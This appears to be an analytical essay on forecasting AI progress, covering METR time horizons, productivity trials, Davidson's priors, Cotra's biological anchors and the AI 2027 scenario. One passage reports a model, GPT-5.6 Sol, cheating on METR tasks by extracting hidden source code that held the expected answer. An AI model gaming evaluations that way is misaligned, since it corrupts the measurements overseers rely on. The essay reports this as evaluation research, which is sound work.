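In a 2017 essay on common errors in predicting AI, Brooks warned against judging a machine's general competence from a single performance. If a person can say that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we can assume they also know roughly how far a Frisbee flies and that it is not food. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could write such a caption without this knowledge. Current language models can easily answer questions about both, so the example is dated. But people still make the related mistake of seeing a system do something once and assuming it can do it every time.

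The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* describes tests by METR, a Californian non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person 4 hours and 49 minutes, but an 80% chance only for tasks that take about 27 minutes. The headline used the longer figure, though few employers would keep an assistant who failed half the time. Small failure rates also add up when a job has many steps. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete all ten steps of a job only about 35% of the time, if the errors are independent and nobody corrects them.

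But reliability can improve quickly. Opus 4.5's results came out at the end of 2025, and by April 2026 the best AI could complete three-hour tasks with an 80% success rate.

Driverless cars have taken longer. Waymo, Google's sister company, runs taxis without drivers in several American cities, but its cars still send requests for help to remote staff. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put many traffic lights out. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm this first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and they sent so many requests that replies were delayed and waiting cars blocked junctions. Waymo suspended the service. On an ordinary day, a passenger could not have known that the cars depended on people in this way.

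### Reorganising the work

Even a reliable technology may spread slowly, because people have to change how they work before it is much use to them. The economic historian Paul David gave the standard example in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took about two more decades to reach half.

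Factory owners had good reasons to delay switching to electricity. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove every machine through rotating shafts and belts. Replacing the engine with one large electric motor saved some fuel but left everything else as it was. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then put machines wherever the work required and build lighter, single-storey factories. But this required new buildings, and few owners would scrap a factory that still made money.

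Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate the invention of AI methods from the development of products, the decision to use them and the slow spread of that use through the economy. Progress in methods can be very fast, they argue, while the later stages move at the speed at which people, organisations and laws change. They expect the slowest spread in areas where mistakes are dangerous. (They also expect people to keep control of AI, but that claim needs separate arguments.)

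Radiology fits their account well. The American public insurance programmes, Medicare and Medicaid, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and it is unclear who would be responsible if software missed a tumour. A better program would not change either fact. But the comparison with electricity has limits. A factory owner had to buy motors and put up a building, whereas an office can start using a new AI model the day it comes out. AI may also be able to help with some of the reorganisation it requires, which electric motors could not do. The history of electricity is therefore a good reason to expect a delay, but not a reliable way to estimate how long it will last.

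### Moving the bottleneck

When AI speeds up one step of a job, the remaining steps can limit how much gets finished. The best evidence comes from software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026 on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table gives their estimates for people who used all three generations of tools: programs that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that carry out whole tasks alone.

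| What they measured | Level after adopting the tools (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

The developers produced 17 times as much code but released only 30% more software. If they had written as many lines by hand as before, AI would have written about 94% of their code. So a prediction like Amodei's could come true even if developers released less than twice as much software as before.

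Demirer and colleagues think the cause is human work that AI has not sped up, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This measures how easily one can replace the other, and such a low value means that each needs the other. In a simplified version with one stage, where code (*C*) and human review (*H*) count equally and both start at 1, finished output would be

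(½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the amount of code doubles and review stays the same, output rises by about 21%. Even with infinite code, output rises by only about 26%. To get much more finished software, a company would have to speed up review as well.

More finished software did not mean more use either. From mid-2025, many more new apps appeared on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and somewhat more on Google Play. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may need longer to find them.

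The developers chose when to adopt AI, so the study is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, although the researchers found no sign that adopters were already pulling ahead before they adopted it. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit may be. The bottleneck could also ease if AI becomes good at review.

The same thing happened to radiologists, who were not left short of work when part of their job was automated. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025) describes a Mayo Clinic radiologist whose AI tool saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image. Radiologists can spend the time they save on other parts of their job, such as advising other doctors, monitoring patients and carrying out procedures. Cheaper and faster imaging has also helped increase demand for scans, and American radiologists'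 caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

### Users misjudge their own gains

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial for METR that tested how well programmers can judge the time AI saves them. Sixteen experienced programmers chose 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each task.

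The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%, but they actually took 19% longer with AI. Economists had predicted a 39% saving and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The trial does not show that AI slowed programmers in general, because its participants worked on large, mature projects with strict standards and knew the code very well. The estimate of the slowdown was also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The gap of about 40 percentage points between what the programmers believed and what happened is more worrying, because most popular claims about productivity rest on what users believe.

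The slowdown reported in 2025 probably does not apply to current tools. For a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) recruited 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. Those ten took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less, although both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true savings were larger, because the people who gained most from AI were reluctant to take part. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers also said they had left tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the selection bias worse.

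People overestimate their gains partly because they confuse speed with value. In the spring of 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them about three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. A researcher who uses AI to build an elaborate chart in ten minutes may have saved a day, but only if the chart was worth spending a day on. Seven respondents reported at least tenfold gains on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating. Few of the people METR emailed replied, however, so the respondents may not be typical.

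Staff at AI companies report the largest gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR, which spent 11 weeks examining the company in 2026, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because progress also depends on computing power and on how well people work together. METR also considered the staff polls very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

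METR has since tried a method that avoids both self-reports and people's reluctance to work without AI. In the pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is good evidence that newer models help more with this kind of task, but the pilot used only one task, with an easily measured result, and nobody did it without AI.

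### Who makes the news

Some people also have a financial reason to predict rapid change. Amodei's company sells the model that he said would write the code. According to Brooks, many Tesla buyers paid in advance for self-driving software because they hoped their cars would soon earn money as taxis. He sees the same pattern in humanoid robots. The head of one company expects them to be in 10% of American homes by 2030, but no comparable technology has ever spread that fast. Brooks has sold rival kinds of robot, so he is not neutral either. But money does not explain every exaggeration, since Frey and Osborne were academics with no product to sell.

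Journalists and readers also prefer the boldest number, and 47% is still the figure that most people remember. In 2016 the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn repeated the exercise for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and put only 9% of jobs at high risk. They looked at the tasks that individual workers do rather than treating everyone in an occupation alike. Their method was arguably better, because two people with the same job title may do quite different work.

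Predictions often become bolder as people repeat them. Hinton allowed that his forecast might take ten years, but later articles usually mention only five. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* goes further and describes his forecast as a prediction that AI would do everything radiologists do. That version is easier to ridicule, so people who mock a failed prediction may exaggerate it as much as its supporters did.

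A detailed story can make an event seem more likely, although every added detail makes the whole story less likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this with professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then break down. The second group gave a higher probability, even though its scenario was only one way relations could break down. An AI takeover scenario with named companies and monthly dates is likely to affect readers the same way.

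Even a careful forecaster may get a misleading headline. Suppose someone gives human-level AI a 20% chance by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 20% chance of not arriving this century. An accurate headline would include all three, but "Expert says AI could match humans by 2030" is shorter and not quite false. The scenario *AI 2027* (2025) had a similar problem because many readers took its title as the forecast. It used 2027 as the single most likely year, but its median dates were later.

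### Is there anything in Amara's law?

People often explain such mistakes with a saying attributed to Roy Amara, who headed the Institute for the Future, an American forecasting organisation. The saying is that we overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. People call it Amara's law, but it is not a finding from data. It also leaves the length of the short run undefined, so a defender can count almost any mistake as support for it.

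Brooks illustrates it with GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The first satellite went up in 1978, and the programme came close to cancellation several times before the military relied on it in the Gulf War of 1991. Now almost every phone uses it. But GPS is a good example only because it succeeded. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener expected human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives by 2000, and neither has gone on to have a large effect as GPS did.

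A proper test would collect short- and long-range forecasts of the same technologies before anyone knew which would succeed. Nobody seems to have done this, and the existing records are mixed. People expected too much too soon from driverless cars and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, which fits the first half of the saying, but forecasts of AI benchmarks and AI companies' revenue contradict it. Kurzweil's predictions are evidence against the second half, that people expect too little in the long run, because those for 2019 were too bold more often than those for 2009.

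Brooks's own predictions erred in both directions over the same eight years. In 2018 he expected electric cars to reach 30% of American sales no earlier than 2027, and some people called him a pessimist. The share in 2025 was about 8%. He also failed to foresee how often SpaceX would launch its Falcon 9 rocket, whose total launches rose from 46 to 582. The length of the forecast explains little of the difference between the two cases.

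Sempere suggests in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that people who practise on short-range questions learn that things usually change more slowly than they expect. This lesson helps them forecast a year ahead but may mislead them over decades. It is a plausible reason good short-range forecasters might underestimate large changes, but it is not evidence that they do.

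### Changes that came fast

Some uses of AI have spread much faster than electricity did. In October 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI reported that 800 million people were using it every week. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing eightfold a year. Customers who spend this much are doing more than trying out a demonstration.

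Businesses have adopted AI more slowly. In July 2026 about 22% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, up from 18% eight months earlier. ChatGPT could still spread quickly, because opening a free website requires no reorganisation. A count of users can make a technology look far more important to the economy than it is, because it ignores how often they use it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. That survey is now old, and later ones show more use at work. A count of firms can understate a technology's importance, because it gives a small shop the same weight as a bank.

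Sceptics have also got the timing wrong. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan, who had won all his settled public bets, bet that no AI would get top marks on most of his exams by 2029. ChatGPT had just earned a D on one of them. Two months later GPT-4 got an A, and Caplan said he expected to lose. Brooks predicted in 2018 that no American city would have a driverless taxi service that let passengers choose where to be picked up and dropped off before 2032. By the end of 2024 Waymo had one in San Francisco that, he admits, "looks and feels like this". He does not count it as a miss, because people still help the cars remotely and they do not always stop where the passenger wants. Those are fair objections to calling the cars driverless, but most passengers would say that the service had arrived within seven years of his prediction, rather than the 14 or more he expected.

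Sceptical forecasts of how much AI would speed up AI research may have failed too. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected much either. After examining Anthropic, METR estimated a speed-up of about two times, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 if the calculation includes other companies' models, so Greenblatt may have been only slightly too low. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily check the estimate.

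Caplan and Brooks were too confident about what machines couldn't do, while Hinton and the car executives were too confident that machines would soon replace people. The reassuring lesson from radiology also depends on what machines can do. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia who studies doctors' pay, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that most jobs are probably reasonably safe in the medium run, because people move to tasks that AI cannot do. He made an exception for AGI, which might leave no such tasks.

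## How do models turn trends into dates, and how far can they be trusted?

Researchers have built four main kinds of model that use past events to estimate when AGI might arrive. The first is based on how many years researchers have tried and failed to build AGI, the second on comparisons between computers and brains, the third on the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, and the fourth on the assumption that AI will speed up its own development. Sarma and colleagues found that the field lacks independent checks of its most influential models.

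All four kinds forecast capability. None has a variable for who could overrule the machines or switch them off, so none gives a date for machine dominance.

### Counting the years of failure

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagined someone who has been in isolation since 1956 and has heard only how much effort people put into AI each year and that nobody has yet built AGI. He asked how likely this person should think AGI is in the years ahead. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

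His starting point was a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Treat each year as a trial with a constant but unknown probability *p* of producing AGI, and begin by treating every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For a given *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The average over all values of *p* is

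∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* = 1/(*n* + 1)

In the same way, the chance of *n* + *m* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing this by the first result gives the chance of *m* more failures after *n* have already happened, which is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). The chance of at least one success in the next *m* years is therefore

*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1)

If AI research began with the Dartmouth workshop in 1956, there have been 70 years of failure, which makes the chance of AGI in the next ten years 10/81, or about 12%. Davidson counted 64 years of failure and got 20% for the 16 years to the end of 2036.

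The answer depends on when the count starts. Someone might start in 2000, arguing that researchers could not afford computing power comparable to the brain's before then. That count would include only 26 failures, raising the chance to 10/37, or 27%. Starting with the Industrial Revolution in 1800 would lower the chance to about 4%.

The chance also depends on what counts as a trial. Counting months instead of years makes almost no difference (120/961, or 12.5%), but counting researchers' work makes a large one. If the field grows so fast that researchers do as much work in the next ten years as in the previous 70, *m* equals *n* and the chance is almost 50%. When Davidson counted each researcher's year of work as a trial, his estimate rose from 20% to 71%.

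He did not believe any of these figures, because Laplace's rule starts from an absurd position. It implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten. Davidson replaced the 50% with a much lower *first-trial probability*. If this is 1/*X*, and the other settings stay as they were, the formula becomes

*m*/(*X* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where *X* is 2. Davidson's central estimate for *X* was 300, which cuts the chance of AGI in the next ten years from 12% to 2.6%. He thought anything from 100 to 1,000 was reasonable, which gives chances from 5.6% down to 0.9%. No other assumption in the model changes the result as much.

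Davidson chose this range by looking at how often comparable efforts had succeeded. One reference class was ambitious technology that a serious scientific field was trying to build, and his 11 examples took a median of 75 years. Another was technology that transformed work and society, which is much rarer. He called all these arguments fairly weak. The table gives his estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036, counting from 1956.

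| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A researcher's year of work | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

He weighted the different versions by intuition, leaving some weight on AGI being impossible, and arrived at an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. Other choices he found plausible gave anything from 1% to 18% by 2036.

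The model is most useful for showing how little past failures reduce the chance of success. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, seventy failures lower the next year's chance only to 1/370. A person who gives AGI a very low chance in the coming decade needs another reason, such as a belief that it was always likely to take many centuries.

But Davidson deliberately left out of the model how close AI already is to AGI, which many people consider the most important evidence. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were not nearly as capable as AGI. Systems have improved so much since then that the omission could now make the figures too low.

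### Comparing computers with brains

In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, Davidson's colleague at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate when *transformative AI* would arrive, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Longterm Wiki's *Biological Anchors* describes the report as one of the most cited formal attempts to do this.

Cotra first estimated the computation needed to train such a system with 2020 methods. She then projected how quickly better methods would reduce that requirement, how quickly computing would become cheaper, and how much the richest project would be willing to spend. The forecast date is the year when that project can afford the computation.

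Her estimates of the requirement came from biology. The lowest anchor was the computation a person has used by about age 32 to learn everything they know. If the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, that comes to 10²⁴ operations over 10⁹ seconds of life. The highest, about 10⁴¹ operations, was an estimate of all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed during evolution. Most of the anchors in between depended on how large an artificial neural network would have to be and how much training it would need.

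The choice of anchor affects the date far more than anything else in the model. The smallest and largest anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷. Even if the amount of computation a project could afford, adjusted for better methods, grew tenfold every two years, it would take 34 years to get from the smallest to the largest. Measuring the brain more precisely would not help much, because the disagreement is over whether training an AI is more like educating one person or evolving a species.

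By 2023 the largest AI models had used more than 10²⁴ operations in training and had not caused anything like an industrial revolution, so the lowest anchor was too low. Cotra had given it little weight. In 2020 her median date was around 2050, and two years later she moved it to around 2040. She moved it partly because language models had improved quickly, and partly because she had decided that AI able to automate most AI research would be enough to transform the world. The second reason lowered the target, so part of the ten-year shift came from a change in what she was forecasting rather than from new evidence about the speed of AI progress.

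### Extending the length of tasks

Most recent forecasts start from measurements of AI systems rather than brains. METR publishes the most influential of these measurements. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, researchers and businesspeople often share METR's chart, usually implying that AI may soon replace much of the world's office work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the underlying test the best available for "extrapolating to very capable AIs".

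Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure that METR plots, the 50% time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to use an expert's estimate instead. An AI system then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* as

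1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *β* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the chance is exactly 50%, so *h* is the time horizon.

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes 80%, and it is always shorter than the 50% horizon. METR put the horizons of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% and 25 minutes for 80%, according to tdko, a user of the forum LessWrong. If the curve held for very short tasks, GPT-5 would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about half a minute or less. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more short tasks.

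A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and the AI usually finishes them much faster. Its chance of success also varies widely among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. The human times are for people new to the project, and an employee who already knows the code could often finish much sooner.

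A forecaster turns the trend into a date by counting the doublings between the current horizon and a target, then multiplying by the time each doubling takes. Suppose the target is a working month of 167 hours and the current horizon is 16 hours. Sixteen hours was about the most METR could measure when it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026. The target is 10.4 times as long, and log₂ 10.4 is about 3.4, so the horizon has to double about 3.4 times. The dates below count from April 2026, when Anthropic announced the model.

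| Time per doubling | Period with roughly this pace | Time to a working month | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Since 2024 | 10 months | Early 2027 |
| 4 months | Since 2023 | 14 months | Mid-2027 |
| 7 months | 2019 to early 2025 | 24 months | Spring 2028 |

The forecast date depends most on the doubling time, which varies with how much of the past a forecaster includes. Poleg gives METR's own fitted doubling times as about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023. Requiring higher reliability also pushes the date back. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 5.5 times its 80% horizon, or about two and a half doublings longer. If later systems have the same gap and the horizon doubles every four months, AI will reach an 80% horizon of one working month about ten months after it reaches a 50% horizon of that length.

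The choice of test tasks can also change the estimated pace. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The systems had not changed, but the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%.

Cotra, who now works at METR, faced such a choice that month when she predicted what the longest 50% horizon would be at the end of 2026. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours, and she chose 24 because progress might recently have sped up. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for the model released two and a half months earlier. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that her forecast already seemed much too conservative.

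Another extrapolation failed even faster. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* concerns questions that an AI has to answer without first writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted a horizon of more than 7 minutes by 2028 and about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. OpenAI released Astra that September, and the researchers roughly estimate its horizon at 15 to 40 minutes. They could not measure its limit well because it solved nearly all of their tasks.

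### When the tasks run out

METR had the same difficulty with its main chart. Few of its tasks take a person more than 16 hours, and the best systems now complete most of the shorter ones, so one or two results on long tasks can greatly change an estimate. Cotra notes that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, slightly more than the gap between 16 hours and a working month.

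Cheating makes the problem worse. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which broke the rules more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the horizon twice more, once excluding them and once counting them as successes. The last column shows how long it would take to reach a horizon of one working month if the horizon doubled every four months.

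| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Time to a working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 16 months |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 5 months |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not stated | Already passed |

METR did not consider any of these values robust. It instead relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. This was probably the right decision, but it means METR used the trend to help interpret a new measurement that was supposed to test the trend.

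A doubling of the time horizon may also represent more progress at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases, and some of the early growth on the chart reflects less progress than it appears to. Outside that range, difficulty did rise roughly as METR assumed. This gives some support to extrapolations that start from several hours, but nobody can check whether the pattern holds for month-long tasks until someone has built enough of them.

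*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that AI systems were weaker at work that required judgement. When METR asked the systems to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

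This matters for any forecast of AGI, because developers can most easily train AI on problems whose answers a computer can check. Most jobs also include work that nobody can check automatically, and a trend measured on checkable problems may not hold for that work.

Figures from inside AI companies suggest that the difference is large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their own researchers give to AI. He estimates that AI is 80% reliable on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extending METR's trend with a general index of AI ability would give tasks 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. The exact multiples are uncertain because Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for impossible requests and faulty tools.

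A constant 33-fold gap would only delay the forecast by about 20 months, or five doublings at four months each. But Naam argues that the gap is growing, because the length of real tasks at OpenAI that AI could complete 80% of the time rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

OpenAI's figures look better at lower success rates. *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents completed 23% of research tasks lasting two to four hours in March 2026 and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete at that success rate at least doubled in seven months. Their 50% horizon on real research in October was still probably less than four hours, well below the 16 hours or more that METR's tests had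 suggested in the spring. Success also varied depending on the type of work, with the agents succeeding in 79% of attempts at monitoring training runs but only 25% of attempts at writing code for running finished models.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, goes beyond extending a trend. In its story, an American company builds an AI in March 2027 that is better at programming than any person. Hundreds of thousands of copies then work on AI research, and the better AI they produce speeds up the research further. By September the company is discovering better methods about 50 times as fast as people could on their own, and superintelligence arrives by the end of the year.

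The dates relied on the assumptions that AI would accelerate research and that the time horizon might grow faster than exponentially even without this help. In that case, each doubling would take about 10% less time than the one before.

That second assumption matters little over short periods and enormously over long ones. If the first doubling takes four months, a system with a 16-hour horizon would reach a working month in 12 months instead of 13.5. Ten doublings, to a task that would take a person about eight years, would take 26 months instead of 40. But the total time for any number of doublings can never be more than

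4 + 4(0.9) + 4(0.9)² + … = 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months

After 40 months, the curve reaches tasks of infinite length.

A physicist who blogs as titotal made this a central criticism in 2025. On such a curve the starting point hardly matters, because even a system with a horizon of one second would reach infinity in the same 40 months. He also argued that the forecasters had little evidence for the curve and that a graph they had publicised did not match their model. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, replied for the group. He accepted several criticisms, including the one about the graph, and revised the model. But he defended faster-than-exponential growth in principle. He argued that an AI that could do everything a person can would be able to complete tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, which ordinary exponential growth can never reach.

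Lifland's argument shows that the curve would have to bend upwards before AI became fully general, but not that the bend has begun. The forecast depends on when it begins. METR found that an ordinary exponential fitted its results from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity.

In August 2025 tdko pointed out that one of the *AI 2027* curves put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of the year, while GPT-5 had reached only 25 minutes. He called this strong evidence against the curve. No model reached four hours by the end of 2025, but Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview there in early 2026, so the curve was only a few months early. Still, one model is weak evidence for the curve, particularly when its horizon is near the limit of METR's tests.

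A later self-assessment of AI 2027 estimated that events in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and updates since then have put the figure between 70% and 90%. AI 2027 predicted a superhuman programmer in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At a constant 65% of the pace, it would arrive about a year late, in March 2028, and at 90% it would arrive around May 2027. Kurzweil also graded his own predictions, but this assessment at least concluded that the scenario had been too fast. The overall percentage is hard to interpret because it averages very different things, such as benchmark scores and company revenue.

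In December 2025 the group released a new model that predicted fully automated programming a few years later than the old one had, mainly because they now expected AI to help researchers less before it could fully replace human programmers. In April 2026 they moved their dates earlier after AI improved faster than they had expected. In both versions the date depends most on how fast AI speeds up research and whether that speed-up can sustain itself.

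### Is the feedback strong enough?

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* explains that some economic models predict automated AI research could squeeze many years of progress into months. Whether this would happen depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose AI has just doubled the speed of research, and doubling it again would require 1.5 times as much research as the last doubling did. At twice the speed, the next doubling would take three-quarters as long as the last, so progress would keep accelerating. If it required three times as much research, it would take 1.5 times as long, and the acceleration would fade. Nobody has measured well how much more research each doubling requires in AI.

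Researchers can measure the speed-up so far. In a public report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the report, which METR was allowed to read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up factor just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

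METR then made its own assessment at Anthropic. From October 2025, the company's combined benchmark score rose 1.9 times as fast as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. It very tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the causes simply add up, AI increased the pace by about 70% of its old level and everything else increased it by about 20%.

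There are good reasons to doubt that the speed-up was this large. Lorica reports that estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and the low end is hardly a speed-up. Infobae adds that the score covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make normal progress afterwards look like acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up. This does not directly contradict METR, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments, but it would mean that AI explains less of the speed-up.

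OpenAI's survey of its researchers gives another way to estimate the benefit. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep their best coding agents for three months. If a team of 60 with agents is worth as much as a team of 100 without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as valuable. This estimate rests on a hypothetical question, but it is much closer to METR's estimate for Anthropic than to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's own staff reported.

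At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September. At October's rate, that would come to about $600,000 over a working year. A speed-up that depends on spending more every month could slow when money or computers run short.

Whether a twofold speed-up puts reality ahead of *AI 2027* depends on what is speeding up. The blogger thezvi thinks METR's result is several months ahead of the scenario, and that a simple extrapolation would put AI that fully automates its own improvement less than a year away. But the scenario's multiplier covers only better methods, whereas METR measured progress from all causes, including more computing power. If methods and computing power each used to provide half the progress, and computing power grew no faster than before, methods would have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double.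 That would put Anthropic even further ahead of the scenario. Lorica's figure for the speed-up is 1.4 when other companies' models are included. On the same assumptions, methods would then be improving 1.8 times as fast, close to the scenario's 1.5 for early 2026.

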